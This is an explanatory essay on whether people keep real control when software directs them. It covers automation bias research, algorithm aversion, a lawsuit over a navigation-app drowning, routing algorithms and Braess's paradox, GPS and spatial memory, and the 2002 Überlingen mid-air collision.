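# Who is in control when software directs people: navigation, flags and automated instructions

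## How software directs people, and what it means to be in control

A decision system is software whose output tells a person what to do, or which person or thing to act on. For example, a car computer might detect a possible engine fault and recommend pulling over. The decision is formally the driver's, who can follow the recommendation, or check the gauges, find nothing wrong and drive home. The driver also knows whether the neighbourhood is a safe place to stop, which the computer has no data on.

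Software now picks routes for drivers, shelves for warehouse workers and cases for investigators. In most of these settings, a person formally makes the final decision. Whether that person also controls the outcome depends partly on how people respond to a computer's advice and partly on the conditions under which they receive it. Psychologists have studied these responses since the early 1990s.

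### Guidance, flags and instructions

The outputs of decision systems differ most in what happens to a person who ignores them. Guidance is output that a person is free to ignore without penalty, such as a suggested route, though a driver who leaves the route may lose a few minutes. A flag marks a person, case or object for someone else's attention or action. An official who ignores a flag often faces no immediate consequence. The harm falls on the person the flag concerns, such as a patient with a suspicious scan, and the official faces consequences only if the case goes badly. An instruction is output that a person is expected or obliged, by an employer, a rule or a law, to carry out, and ignoring it can bring a reprimand, lost pay or a charge of misconduct.

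The wording on the screen does not settle whether software is giving a person guidance or an instruction. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. Physicians may prescribe against its recommendations, so its output is formally guidance. But it works much like an instruction, because physicians who go against it risk being flagged as "overprescribers", which could damage their reputation and, at worst, lead to the loss of their licence.

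### Automation bias and the flight experiment

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the available evidence warrants. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, describe it more loosely as over-reliance on automated recommendations. Under the first definition, someone who follows a wrong output when no available evidence contradicts it has made a mistake but hasn't shown bias.

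The bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on an automated output that is wrong, as when the driver pulls over as instructed although every gauge reads normal. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not point it out. For example, when the temperature gauge climbs into the red, the driver carries on because the computer gives no warning.

Both terms come from research on cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) established the idea by comparing people doing the same simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, details an experiment with the same design and error rates. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button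 whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Each student faced 100 such events over eight trials. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended the response. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid gave a correct prompt for 88 events, no prompt for six, and a prompt that contradicted the instruments for another six.

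| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, of the 6 without a prompt | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong prompts followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that students with the aid missed 41% of unprompted events, while those without it missed 3%, and that aided students obeyed 65% of wrong prompts. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong prompts.

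The bottom row is just as important. Skitka and colleagues wrote in their abstract that participants without automation outperformed those who had it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the aided group did better over the whole session. Still, a student who obeyed every prompt and never looked at an instrument would have scored 88, so the aided students, who also had infallible gauges, added almost nothing to what the machine could achieve alone.

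The students thought that the aid caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, so high regard for it does not explain their errors. In further studies, Skitka tested remedies that many organisations would try first. Adding a second crew member made no difference to errors of omission or commission, and neither did putting the word "Verify" next to each prompt. Telling students in training that they must check every prompt did not help significantly. Teaching them about automation bias cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change errors of omission.

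Putting the evidence side by side did remove the bias. In written scenarios, including the one about the car with the engine warning, people learned how reliable the computer and the gauges were before choosing. They showed no general preference for the computer and mostly followed the better source, with some leaning towards whichever source recommended action when acting had few drawbacks. Skitka concluded that people at the flight display had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and dismissing what they saw.

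Pilots did no better than the students at a desktop simulator, whose results alone would be weak evidence about professionals. In one simulation that Aviation Today describes, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, though they wrote afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), found a related lapse in both novices and experts, who monitored automation less under heavy workload. Simple practice did not correct this.

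### Counting changed judgments

The flight experiment could not show what a student would have decided about a particular event without the prompt. To address this, later researchers asked specialists to decide first alone, then again after seeing the software's output. They counted how often a correct first judgment changed to match a wrong output. The same method can be used to study people who accept wrong answers from chatbots.

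*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests fail when a sample contains too little tumour DNA. At least two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again with an AI model's prediction on the screen. The predictions came from a working model with its natural faults, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells.

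In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, participants crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all aided estimates, within the 6–11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties.

That 7% could understate or overstate the AI's influence. It is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right and this error could not occur, so the rate among the AI's wrong predictions must be higher. But no group repeated the task without AI. Specialists are known to disagree about tumour percentages, and a person who looks twice at a borderline image may estimate above 25% one time and below it the other, even without software. Some of the 38 changes, and some of the 29, are probably ordinary inconsistency.

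Average accuracy still improved with the AI. The mean distance from the true value fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under a ten-second countdown. There were 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, but the countdown made them worse, raising their average error from 19.4 points to 27.8.

A finer measure, the weight of advice, captures shifts that cross no threshold. If *I* is the first estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, then

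w = (F − I) / (A − I)

so that 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of 0.5. If the true figure is 15%, that half-step also counts as one of the harmful changes. In a regression built on the same idea, Rosbach and colleagues found a weight of 0.55 on the participant's own first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's prediction. A near-even split is no fault in itself, since averaging two independent opinions of similar quality is usually sensible. The worrying result is that the pull remained, somewhat weaker, when the AI's prediction was further from the truth than the participant's own.

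### Rejecting good advice

People sometimes defer to software too little, as well as too much. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave a name to the failure of choosing a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that forecasts better. Participants decided whether to tie their rewards to an algorithm's predictions or to a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that this is because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

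Later work suggests that whether people prefer AI or human judgment depends a good deal on the task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an analysis of 163 earlier studies that set out to reconcile the conflicting findings. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they tended to prefer humans. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research in which aversion to algorithms was often stronger among specialists. The more experienced participants in the pathology study also relied less on the AI, which protects them from its errors but makes them less accurate when it is right.

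How often a person overrides a system, meaning they decide to depart from what it says, is poor evidence of control on its own. A reviewer who overrides 2% of outputs may not be paying attention, or may be working with very good software.

### Nominal and effective control

Nominal control is the formal authority to decide. Effective control is having the information, time, skill and freedom from penalty needed to use that authority. Four questions help to tell them apart in any given system:

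- Who sets the goal?
- What can the person see?
- Can the person refuse in time, and at what cost?
- Who can change the system?

A person may have complete freedom in each case and still serve an aim that someone else chose. A car's manufacturer, for example, decides how sensitive the engine warning is. A manufacturer that fears claims for ruined engines will set the warning to go off early, and drivers will make needless stops as a result.

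Skitka's scenario studies show how much depends on what a person can see. Contrary evidence must also be within practical reach. Jovchevski and colleagues count it as accessible only if someone trained for the role could recognise it with reasonable effort. A contradicting laboratory value twelve screens deep would probably not qualify during an overloaded shift.

Refusing to follow software takes time, and it can have bad consequences even for people with great formal power. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools such as COMPAS, which estimates the likelihood that a defendant will reoffend. Many respondents did not think these tools predicted particularly reliably, but preferred to use them anyway because doing so lowered their own professional risk. Training these people to be more vigilant would not help, since they already see the weakness of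 the output.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can slightly modify its forecasts. An organisation could use that finding to get good forecasts accepted, or to give staff a feeling of control over a system they cannot really alter.

Philosophers have asked what would make human control *meaningful*. The best-known account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018), sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own moral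 responsibility for its effects.

Neither tracking nor tracing requires someone to press a button each time. A fully automatic brake might satisfy both conditions. A clerk's approval of every output may satisfy neither if the clerk doesn't understand what the outputs mean. An engine warning that is the same on a safe street and a dangerous one fails to track a reason that matters, unless the driver takes the danger into account. Tracing fails when the engineer knows the warning's limits, the driver relies on it without knowing them, and neither of them both understands the system and accepts responsibility for the result. The account is less helpful when the designer, employer and user have conflicting reasons, because it is then unclear whose reasons the system should track. The question of who sets the goal therefore has to be answered separately.

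People blame someone for a failure even when they can't trace who was responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what the machine did. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, whose crew suddenly had to fly by hand after the autopilot disconnected. Human review can put office workers in the same position. A reviewer who has seconds per case and is penalised for disagreeing with the software will stop few errors, yet the reviewer's name is on every one of them. European law tries to prevent this by requiring human involvement to be more than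 a formality.

### Whether deference is wrong in itself

Most criticism of automation bias concerns the errors it causes. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the strong form of the bias is also wrong because it interferes with the operator's own agency. They call the bias strong when a person has considered contrary evidence and follows an output regardless. They call it weak when the person follows the output without consulting contrary evidence within reach, which is a kind of negligence.

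Jovchevski and colleagues' main example is a radiologist whose software classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist notices irregular edges and a history of heavy smoking, knows both are established warning signs, and judges the nodule probably not benign, but discharges the patient anyway because the system seems to have more authority. This action is not self-governed because it contradicts the radiologist's own judgment. They accept that this argument covers only operators who are confident in their own view, since a doubtful operator who trusts the system more acts consistently by following it. But they argue that a doubtful operator's autonomy still requires the ability to trust the system less as its errors accumulate. They add that workplaces that demand a lengthy justification for every disagreement with the system teach staff to stop seeing themselves as legitimate judges.

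According to one moral argument, when a life or a person's basic interests are at stake, the human has a duty to answer for the decision with reasons about the case. "The system is usually right" is a reason about the system, so under this argument it cannot fulfill that duty on its own.

How often strong bias occurs is uncertain. In Skitka's scenarios, people who had both sources before them did not discount the gauges, which is evidence against strong bias. As evidence for it, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a trust game. Among participants who had judged another player very likely to refuse cooperation, only 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% after advice labelled as coming from an AI. They also cite the pathology experiment, which fits less well. Its participants had formed their own judgments at least two weeks earlier, so a changed answer does not show that anyone weighed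 a conviction they still held against the advice on the screen and then followed the advice.

Independent judgment is harder to defend when the machine is the better judge. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks they cannot check. The flight task doesn't qualify, because although the aid beat the unaided students by 88 to about 84, checking the gauges would have beaten both. Suppose there were no gauges, each decision had two options, and the machine was right 88% of the time and the person 84%, with unrelated errors. When the two disagreed, the machine would be right in about 58% of cases. Following it would then be the better policy, and an operator who insisted on independent judgment would harm more people than one who deferred. But the margin is thin, so a disagreement is a good reason to get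 a second opinion or another test where one is available.

Jovchevski and colleagues also identify excessive trust largely by whether the decision turned out wrong, which is a problem because a pathologist facing the screen cannot tell whether the next change of mind will be an improvement, like the 29, or a mistake, like the 38. Their example of a loan officer suggests a better standard. The officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but defers to a high-risk score despite knowing that the system's data contained too few people with that kind of work. The fault is clear before anyone learns whether the loan was repaid, because the officer had a specific reason to distrust that score. By this standard, an operator may defer to a generally superior machine until such a reason appears, but has a duty to look for one and act on it.

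The two remedies they propose are reflection machines, which question the operator about an output, and "defeaters", which display the evidence against it. Skitka's students ignored a one-word prompt to verify that stayed on the screen, but the bias disappeared when the competing evidence was in plain view. Reflection machines ask more pointed questions than that prompt did, so the comparison is not exact, but the older results favour showing people the contrary evidence.

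## Car navigation: drivers who follow the route

Philip Paxson drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, on the night of September 30, 2022. He was driving home from his daughter's ninth birthday party through a neighbourhood he didn't know. His Jeep went over the edge of a bridge and fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek. Much of the bridge had collapsed in 2013, and nobody had repaired it. His family says Google Maps directed him along that route.

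Paxson had complete nominal control because the route was only guidance, unlike one that an employer requires a delivery worker to follow. His effective control depended on whether he could see the gap in time to stop.

### The bridge over Snow Creek

State troopers found no barriers or warning signs on the road, according to WHYY's *Google sued for negligence after man drove off collapsed bridge* (2023). The State Patrol said that neither local nor state officials maintained the bridge. The company that developed the neighbourhood had dissolved. WCNC Charlotte (2023) reported that the bridge is on a private road, and that both the county and the state transportation department said they had no authority to fix it. Community members put up concrete barricades after Paxson's death.

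Google's part in the death is still an allegation. Paxson's widow, Alicia, sued Google for negligence in September 2023, along with several companies she says were responsible for the bridge. She says her husband looked up the way home on Google Maps shortly before leaving, and her lawyers allege the app directed him across the creek.

The earlier warnings are the best-documented part of the case. In September 2020, a Hickory resident used the "suggest an edit" feature in Google Maps to report that the bridge had washed away, and she wrote again that November. McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023) quotes one report: "GPS sends people down here, which is especially dangerous for emergency vehicles". Google confirmed by email that it had received the November report and was reviewing it. The family alleges that Google did nothing more, and that the app still showed the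 road as passable in April 2023, six months after the death. WCNC Charlotte compared screenshots and found that MapQuest, a rival service, showed the gap in the road but Google Maps did not.

Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. No judgment or settlement appears to be public, so it remains unproven that Paxson was following the app, or that Google was negligent.

Courts have sometimes put the responsibility on the user. Lauren Rosenberg sued Google after a car struck her while she was following Google's walking directions in Utah. The court sided with Google, and Augmented Legality's *Google Maps Shows the Path to Avoiding Liability for User Injuries* (2011) took the ruling to mean that users are chiefly responsible for their own safety. Techdirt's *Can Google Be Held Liable For Man Who Died Following Google Maps* (2023) argued that Google should have handled the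 Hickory reports better, but doubted that it had been negligent.

North Carolina also recognises contributory negligence, a defence that can defeat a claim entirely if the victim's carelessness helped cause the harm. A court considering it would have to ask what Paxson could see on an unlit road in the rain and whether a careful driver would have stopped, which is close to asking whether he had effective control.

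In a similar accident in India in November 2024, three men following Google Maps died when their car fell from an unfinished bridge into the Ramganga River. Police opened a case against four public works engineers and an unnamed Google Maps official, according to Deccan Herald's *PWD, Google Maps officials booked in Bareilly bridge death case*. If the accounts of these two accidents are right, a solid barrier or a correct map could have prevented either one.

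### How an app computes a route

A navigation app treats the road network as a graph, with junctions as nodes and the stretches of road between them as edges. Each edge has a weight, usually the expected time to drive it, and the best route is the path with the lowest total weight.

Checking every possible path would take too long, so apps use faster methods. Many of these build on an algorithm that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. It works outwards from the starting point:

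1. Give the starting point a total of zero.
2. Among the junctions reached so far, take the one with the lowest total and mark that total as final.
3. For each road leading on from there, add its cost, and keep the new total for the next junction if it is lower than the old one.
4. Repeat until the destination's total is final.

If no edge has a negative weight, the computed route is guaranteed to have the lowest total weight, but only according to the weights in the data. Suppose the drive home takes six minutes over a creek bridge and nine minutes by another route. If the bridge has collapsed, the app should delete its edge or give it an infinite weight, so that it chooses the nine-minute route. If nobody has recorded the collapse, the edge keeps the weight of an ordinary short road, and the app's calculation, though correct for its data, directs the driver to the collapsed bridge.

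Live traffic data does not necessarily correct the mistake. A formula that traffic engineers often use, and that Bang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance*, adopt for their simulations, gives the travel time on a road as

t = t₀ × (1 + 0.15 × (x / c)⁴)

where t₀ is the time on an empty road, x is the flow of vehicles and c is the road's capacity. At full capacity the trip takes 15% longer than on an empty road, and at twice the capacity it takes 3.4 times as long. The cost is lowest when nobody uses the road, so a collapsed bridge never looks congested. The Paxson family argues that the lack of traffic should have been a clue, since no driver had crossed the bridge since 2013. On a little-used residential road, though, an app would need some way to tell a closed bridge from a quiet one.

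A navigation app needs more data about each road than whether it is closed. A low stone arch delays a car by a few seconds, but the app should never route a tall lorry through it. A dirt track may be a fair shortcut in dry weather, but vehicles may get stuck on it after heavy rain. An app that has only the shape of the road network will treat the arch and the track as ordinary roads, and will often choose them because they are short.

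Even complete data leaves open what the app should minimise. Navigation systems usually work without information on road safety, as Lin (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating New Risks in Location-Aware Technologies*, points out with an example in which Google Maps recommended a faster but more dangerous road. An app could include safety by adding a penalty to the travel time:

cost = minutes + k × risk

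Suppose a mountain road takes 10 minutes and has a risk score of 0.6, while a main road takes 13 minutes and has a risk score of 0.1. If k is 0, the software picks the mountain road because it is three minutes faster. If k is 10, the software picks the main road, because adding k times the risk score to the minutes gives 14 for the main road and 16 for the mountain road. The driver sees a blue line on a map either way. Whoever sets k decides how many minutes a given amount of danger is worth, and the driver usually has no way to find out what value they chose.

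### The record of accidents

The largest systematic study of navigation accidents, *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (2017), is now old. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues studied how navigation technology contributes to serious incidents. They contacted police departments and national agencies in the United States and Germany but found no database of such cases, so they searched English-language news published since 2010. After removing opinion columns and duplicates, they had reports of 158 separate incidents.

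Fifty-two people died in the collected incidents. Crashes made up 57% of them, and in another 20% people got stuck, often in remote country. Most of the rest were long detours, including one by a group of skiers who set out for La Plagne in the Alps and arrived in Plagne, a town 715 km away.

Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science classified what had gone wrong with the technology. They could assign a cause to 120 incidents.

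| Technological cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect road attributes | 64 |
| Unclear instructions or display | 18 |
| Poor or unexplained choice of route | 18 |
| Confusion between places with similar names | 8 |
| Wrong location for an address | 7 |
| Missing or incorrect roads | 5 |

Road attributes were at fault in 53% of these cases. Physical features such as width and surface accounted for 30 of the 64, and clearance height for 17. Temporary blockages accounted for only three and limits on bridges for two, so an accident like Paxson's would have been unusual in the collection, and a lorry driver hitting a low bridge was more typical.

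News reports are a skewed sample. Editors prefer stories about deaths and bizarre mistakes, so fatal incidents are probably overrepresented in the collection. Reporters are also more likely to mention the navigation device when a car has driven into a swamp than when it has rear-ended another car. This may partly explain why single-vehicle collisions made up 57% of the crashes in the collection, compared with 15% in a representative sample of crashes reported to American police.

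The evidence that non-local drivers are at greater risk is weak. The researchers could classify the driver as local or non-local in only 63% of incidents, and 78% of those drivers were non-local. Depending on who the unclassified drivers were, the true share in the collection could be anywhere from about half to 86%. People also use navigation more when they are away from home, so nobody can tell whether 78% is high without knowing what share of all guided trips non-local drivers make.

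The same gap makes it impossible to work out how dangerous navigation is. More than a billion people use it, and nobody counts the trips that end safely or the accidents a clear spoken instruction prevents. Drivers also get lost without satellite navigation. James Kim, an American journalist, died in Oregon in 2006 after he and his family took a remote mountain road they had found on a paper map. The 158 incidents show that following a route can kill people, and how, but not that drivers would be safer without the app.

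### Deference, bad data and distraction

Most of these accidents required both a wrong route and a driver who followed it, so they cannot be divided into 53% caused by bad data and the rest caused by trusting drivers. Control depends on whether the driver had evidence against the route and a chance to act on it.

Some drivers have followed navigation directions despite strong evidence in view that the route was wrong. One tourist drove a rental car across a beach and into the Atlantic Ocean. A driver in Belgium who was heading for a nearby railway station ended up in Croatia after passing road signs in several languages. These are errors of commission, and they fit the definition of automation bias.

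Other drivers had little information to guide them. One who drove into a swamp explained, "This was the road it told me to take", and added that the area was unfamiliar. Another was driving at night where a motorway ramp ran right beside a railway line. When the device gave the instruction to turn right, the driver turned onto the tracks. Ten kilometres later a train destroyed the car, though the driver jumped out in time. The driver had plenty of evidence over those ten kilometres that something was wrong, but the original mistake came from an ambiguous instruction.

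In the most dangerous cases, drivers found out too late that the route was bad. A Canadian couple in Nevada chose the "shortest path" option, which led them onto a little-maintained road. They were stuck there for 49 days, and the husband died. They had made a choice, but the menu did not show what the shorter distance involved. By the time a driver sees how bad such a road is, turning round may be as hard as going on, so the freedom to override the route is of little use.

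By his family's account, Paxson was one of the drivers who had little information to check the route against, because rain and darkness hid the gap and there was no barrier or sign. If so, his death is not evidence of automation bias, since no available evidence contradicted the route. He lived about four miles away, so a researcher might well have classified him as a local driver, but he lacked the knowledge of the collapse that kept people near the bridge safe.

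Distraction played a part in 21 fatal incidents, nearly half of the total, and a large share of the deaths involved neither a bad route nor deference to the navigation system. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map.

These differences matter for prevention. At the time of the study, many devices showed a general warning to pay attention when the driver switched them on. Lin and colleagues note that such warnings are known to be ineffective, which agrees with Skitka's finding that the word "Verify" did not help students using a flight display. They recommend that map companies hold back a road until they have good data on at least its surface and clearance, and that apps take account of the vehicle and the weather. But people who live on poorly mapped rural roads also need directions. A specific warning, such as "unpaved for the next 40 km", would keep the road available and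 give the driver a reason to refuse it before it is too late.

Following the app is usually sensible on an ordinary trip. It has information about traffic and road layout that the driver lacks, and a wrong turn normally adds a few minutes. A driver who sees a closure sign, standing water or a road that turns to dirt has reason to distrust the route and should stop.

### When everyone follows the same advice

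A route can be correct for each driver and still make everyone late. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can slow down all of its users. In the usual example, 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same destination by one of two routes:

- The northern route begins on a narrow road and ends on a wide one.
- The southern route begins on a wide road and ends on a narrow one.

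A wide road always takes 45 minutes. A narrow road takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use it. The drivers split evenly, because if one route had more traffic, some of its drivers would switch. Each trip then takes

2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now suppose that an app shows everyone a side street that joins the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. The first driver to try it spends 20 minutes on each narrow road and arrives in 40 minutes, a saving of 25. Others see the same saving and follow. Once all 4,000 drivers use the side street, each trip takes

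4,000/100 + 0 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes.

Every driver's trip now takes 80 minutes, 15 more than before. A driver who switched back to one of the old routes alone would spend 40 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, for a total of 85. The app's advice is therefore correct for each driver. Any driver can ignore it, but no driver acting alone can get back to 65 minutes.

Closing the side street would restore the 65 minutes, but a planner who could assign routes would do slightly better by keeping it open. The best plan sends 500 drivers through the side street and splits the other 3,500 evenly between the old routes. The 500 take 45 minutes and the others 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. But each of the 3,500 could save more than 20 minutes by disobeying. If one in seven of them does so, 1,000 cars use the side street and the average rises to 65 minutes, the same as with the street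 closed.

Bang and colleagues try to plan for this disobedience. Their system aims for the lowest total travel time across the network, whereas navigation apps typically minimise each user's travel time. It computes the ideal flow on each road, estimates how likely each driver is to follow a given recommendation, and then chooses recommendations that should bring actual traffic close to the ideal. They tested it on a simulated grid of 16 junctions, where it predicted compliance correctly about 86% of the time and reduced travel times compared with simpler strategies. But the simulated drivers chose according to a formula, so the test is weak evidence of how real drivers would behave.

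A planner who allows for disobedience may also recommend a slower route to the drivers who obey. In Braess's network, a planner who expects one driver in seven to ignore any advice could tell all 4,000 to avoid the side street. About 570 would use it anyway, which is close to the ideal number. Traffic would flow well overall, but the drivers who obeyed would take about 68 minutes and those who disobeyed about 46. The drivers who obeyed would probably not know that their route was slower. An operator that wanted to keep their trust would have to tell them.

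Real road networks are more complicated than the one in Braess's example. Side streets have junctions, speed limits and little room, and navigation software with live traffic data will route some cars away from them once they fill up. The example proves that good individual advice can harm everyone, but not that it usually does.

Shortcuts can cause problems for people who live along them, even when drivers benefit. The Swiss National Science Foundation article *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes Easter holiday traffic on the A13 motorway. Navigation systems send cars off the congested road and into the villages around San Bernardino until local people cannot get through. In Herisau, apps have sent cars and delivery vans bound for a residential street up a steep gravel path closed to vehicles. The drivers also ignored the signs.

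In a study covered by the article, Eve Schade, Gian-Luca Savino and others at the University of St. Gallen collected English-language news about such disruptions and found 90 incidents between 2010 and 2023. Half were traffic jams, and a third came from heavy vehicles, often on roads unsuited to them. The collection has the same weakness as the accident study, since a village that gets quieter because an app sends traffic elsewhere rarely makes the news. It does show that the problem occurs and what form it takes.

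Residents of these places cannot refuse a route as drivers can. They can ask the authorities to close a street or ban a turn, and some apps let them report errors. Savino says such local measures tend to move the cars to the next neighbourhood. His group would prefer changes to the routing algorithms, or apps that tell drivers about the effects of each route and let them choose. A lorry driver could then decide whether to spend ten more minutes in a jam or go through a quiet residential area.

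In Braess's example, when all 4,000 drivers use the side street, one considerate driver who returns to an old route loses five minutes. The other 3,999 each save about 0.6 seconds, or 40 minutes in total. The group gains far more time than the driver loses, but nobody will notice, and the next driver has little reason to do the same. Informing drivers may work better when the harm is visible, such as a lorry outside a school. For ordinary congestion, a toll or a change in the algorithm is more likely to work, because neither relies on thousands of drivers volunteering for a slower trip.

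### Whether drivers lose the skill

Effective control requires skill, and drivers who always follow a route may stop learning their way around. If so, each correct route they follow would leave them slightly less able to notice the app's mistakes.

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers on finding their way through virtual environments without help. Those who had used GPS more over their lifetimes had worse spatial memory. This result alone doesn't show that GPS use harms spatial memory, because people who easily get lost have more reason to use GPS.

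Dahmani and Bohbot had two answers to that objection. Heavy users did not report a poorer sense of direction, as would be expected if a poor sense of direction had led them to use GPS. The researchers also retested 13 of the participants three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. Both findings suggest that GPS was the cause, but neither proves it. People judge their own sense of direction imperfectly, and one or two unusual people could produce the pattern in a group of 13. A change in health or work could also lead someone both to use GPS more and to remember places less well. A convincing test would randomly assign people to drive with or without navigation for months and then compare them.

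Short experiments can assign people at random, and they show an effect during the trip. Javadi and colleagues (2017) scanned the brains of 24 people as they navigated a simulation of Soho in London. Activity in the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, changed with the layout of the streets ahead when people chose their own way, but not when they followed instructions. In an earlier simulation study that Lin and colleagues cite, Gardony and colleagues found that navigation aids may impair people's ability to take in their surroundings and keep their bearings. A driver who pays less attention to the streets will remember less about them, but that is different from losing the ability to learn a route when the app is off.

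The older field studies are closer to everyday life, but they cannot isolate a cause. Leshed and colleagues interviewed and observed drivers and found that GPS users were less engaged with the places they drove through. Aporta and Higgs argued that GPS had alienated many Inuit hunters from wayfinding skills their communities had relied on for thousands of years.

The loss would matter more to the hunters than to most drivers, because a hunter whose device fails far from home may depend on those skills to survive, while a commuter can read signs or ask for help. A better spatial memory would not have saved someone in Paxson's position either, since he was new to the road and had never seen the gap. Habitual use of navigation probably reduces what people learn about the places they pass through, but it is still uncertain whether it permanently weakens their ability to learn.

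## Aircraft collision warnings: when pilots must obey the machine

A driver can ignore a navigation app, but an airline pilot must climb when the aircraft's collision warning system calls out "climb", even if an air traffic controller has just ordered a descent. An international rule settled this in 2003, a year after two aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the warning system and the other obeyed the controller.

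### The collision over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at a right angle near the German town of Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers.

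Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS memory. The times below come from its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
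| 36 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. In the same second, TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing, whose pilot obeys. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says, "It says 'climb'". The pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 30 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledges it. |
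| 27 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down again. |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio. The controller does not hear it. |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster. The copilot repeats that it says "climb". |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people died. The copilot who twice pointed out the advisory was sitting behind the two pilots and had no official role on the flight.

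### The control room and the rulebooks

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending after TCAS had issued an instruction to climb. The BFU also blamed the management of the Swiss air traffic company and the international rules, not only the people nearest the accident, who often take the blame when an automated system is involved.

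The controller was working with one assistant, who was not qualified to control aircraft. The other controller had gone to rest, which management had tolerated on quiet nights for years. A delayed Airbus then needed guidance into Friedrichshafen on a different screen and radio frequency, so the controller had to roll his chair between two workstations. Maintenance work had removed the visual alert that normally warns of a conflict. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

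Technicians had also switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup was faulty. The controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) argued that the BFU should have paid more attention to the risk assessment that such maintenance work requires.

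The rules were contradictory. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, said pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory, but ICAO's operating procedures said that nothing should prevent pilots from using their "best judgement and full authority". The TCAS manufacturer described the system as a backup to air traffic control, yet told pilots to follow it when the two conflicted. One page of the Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, while another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory.

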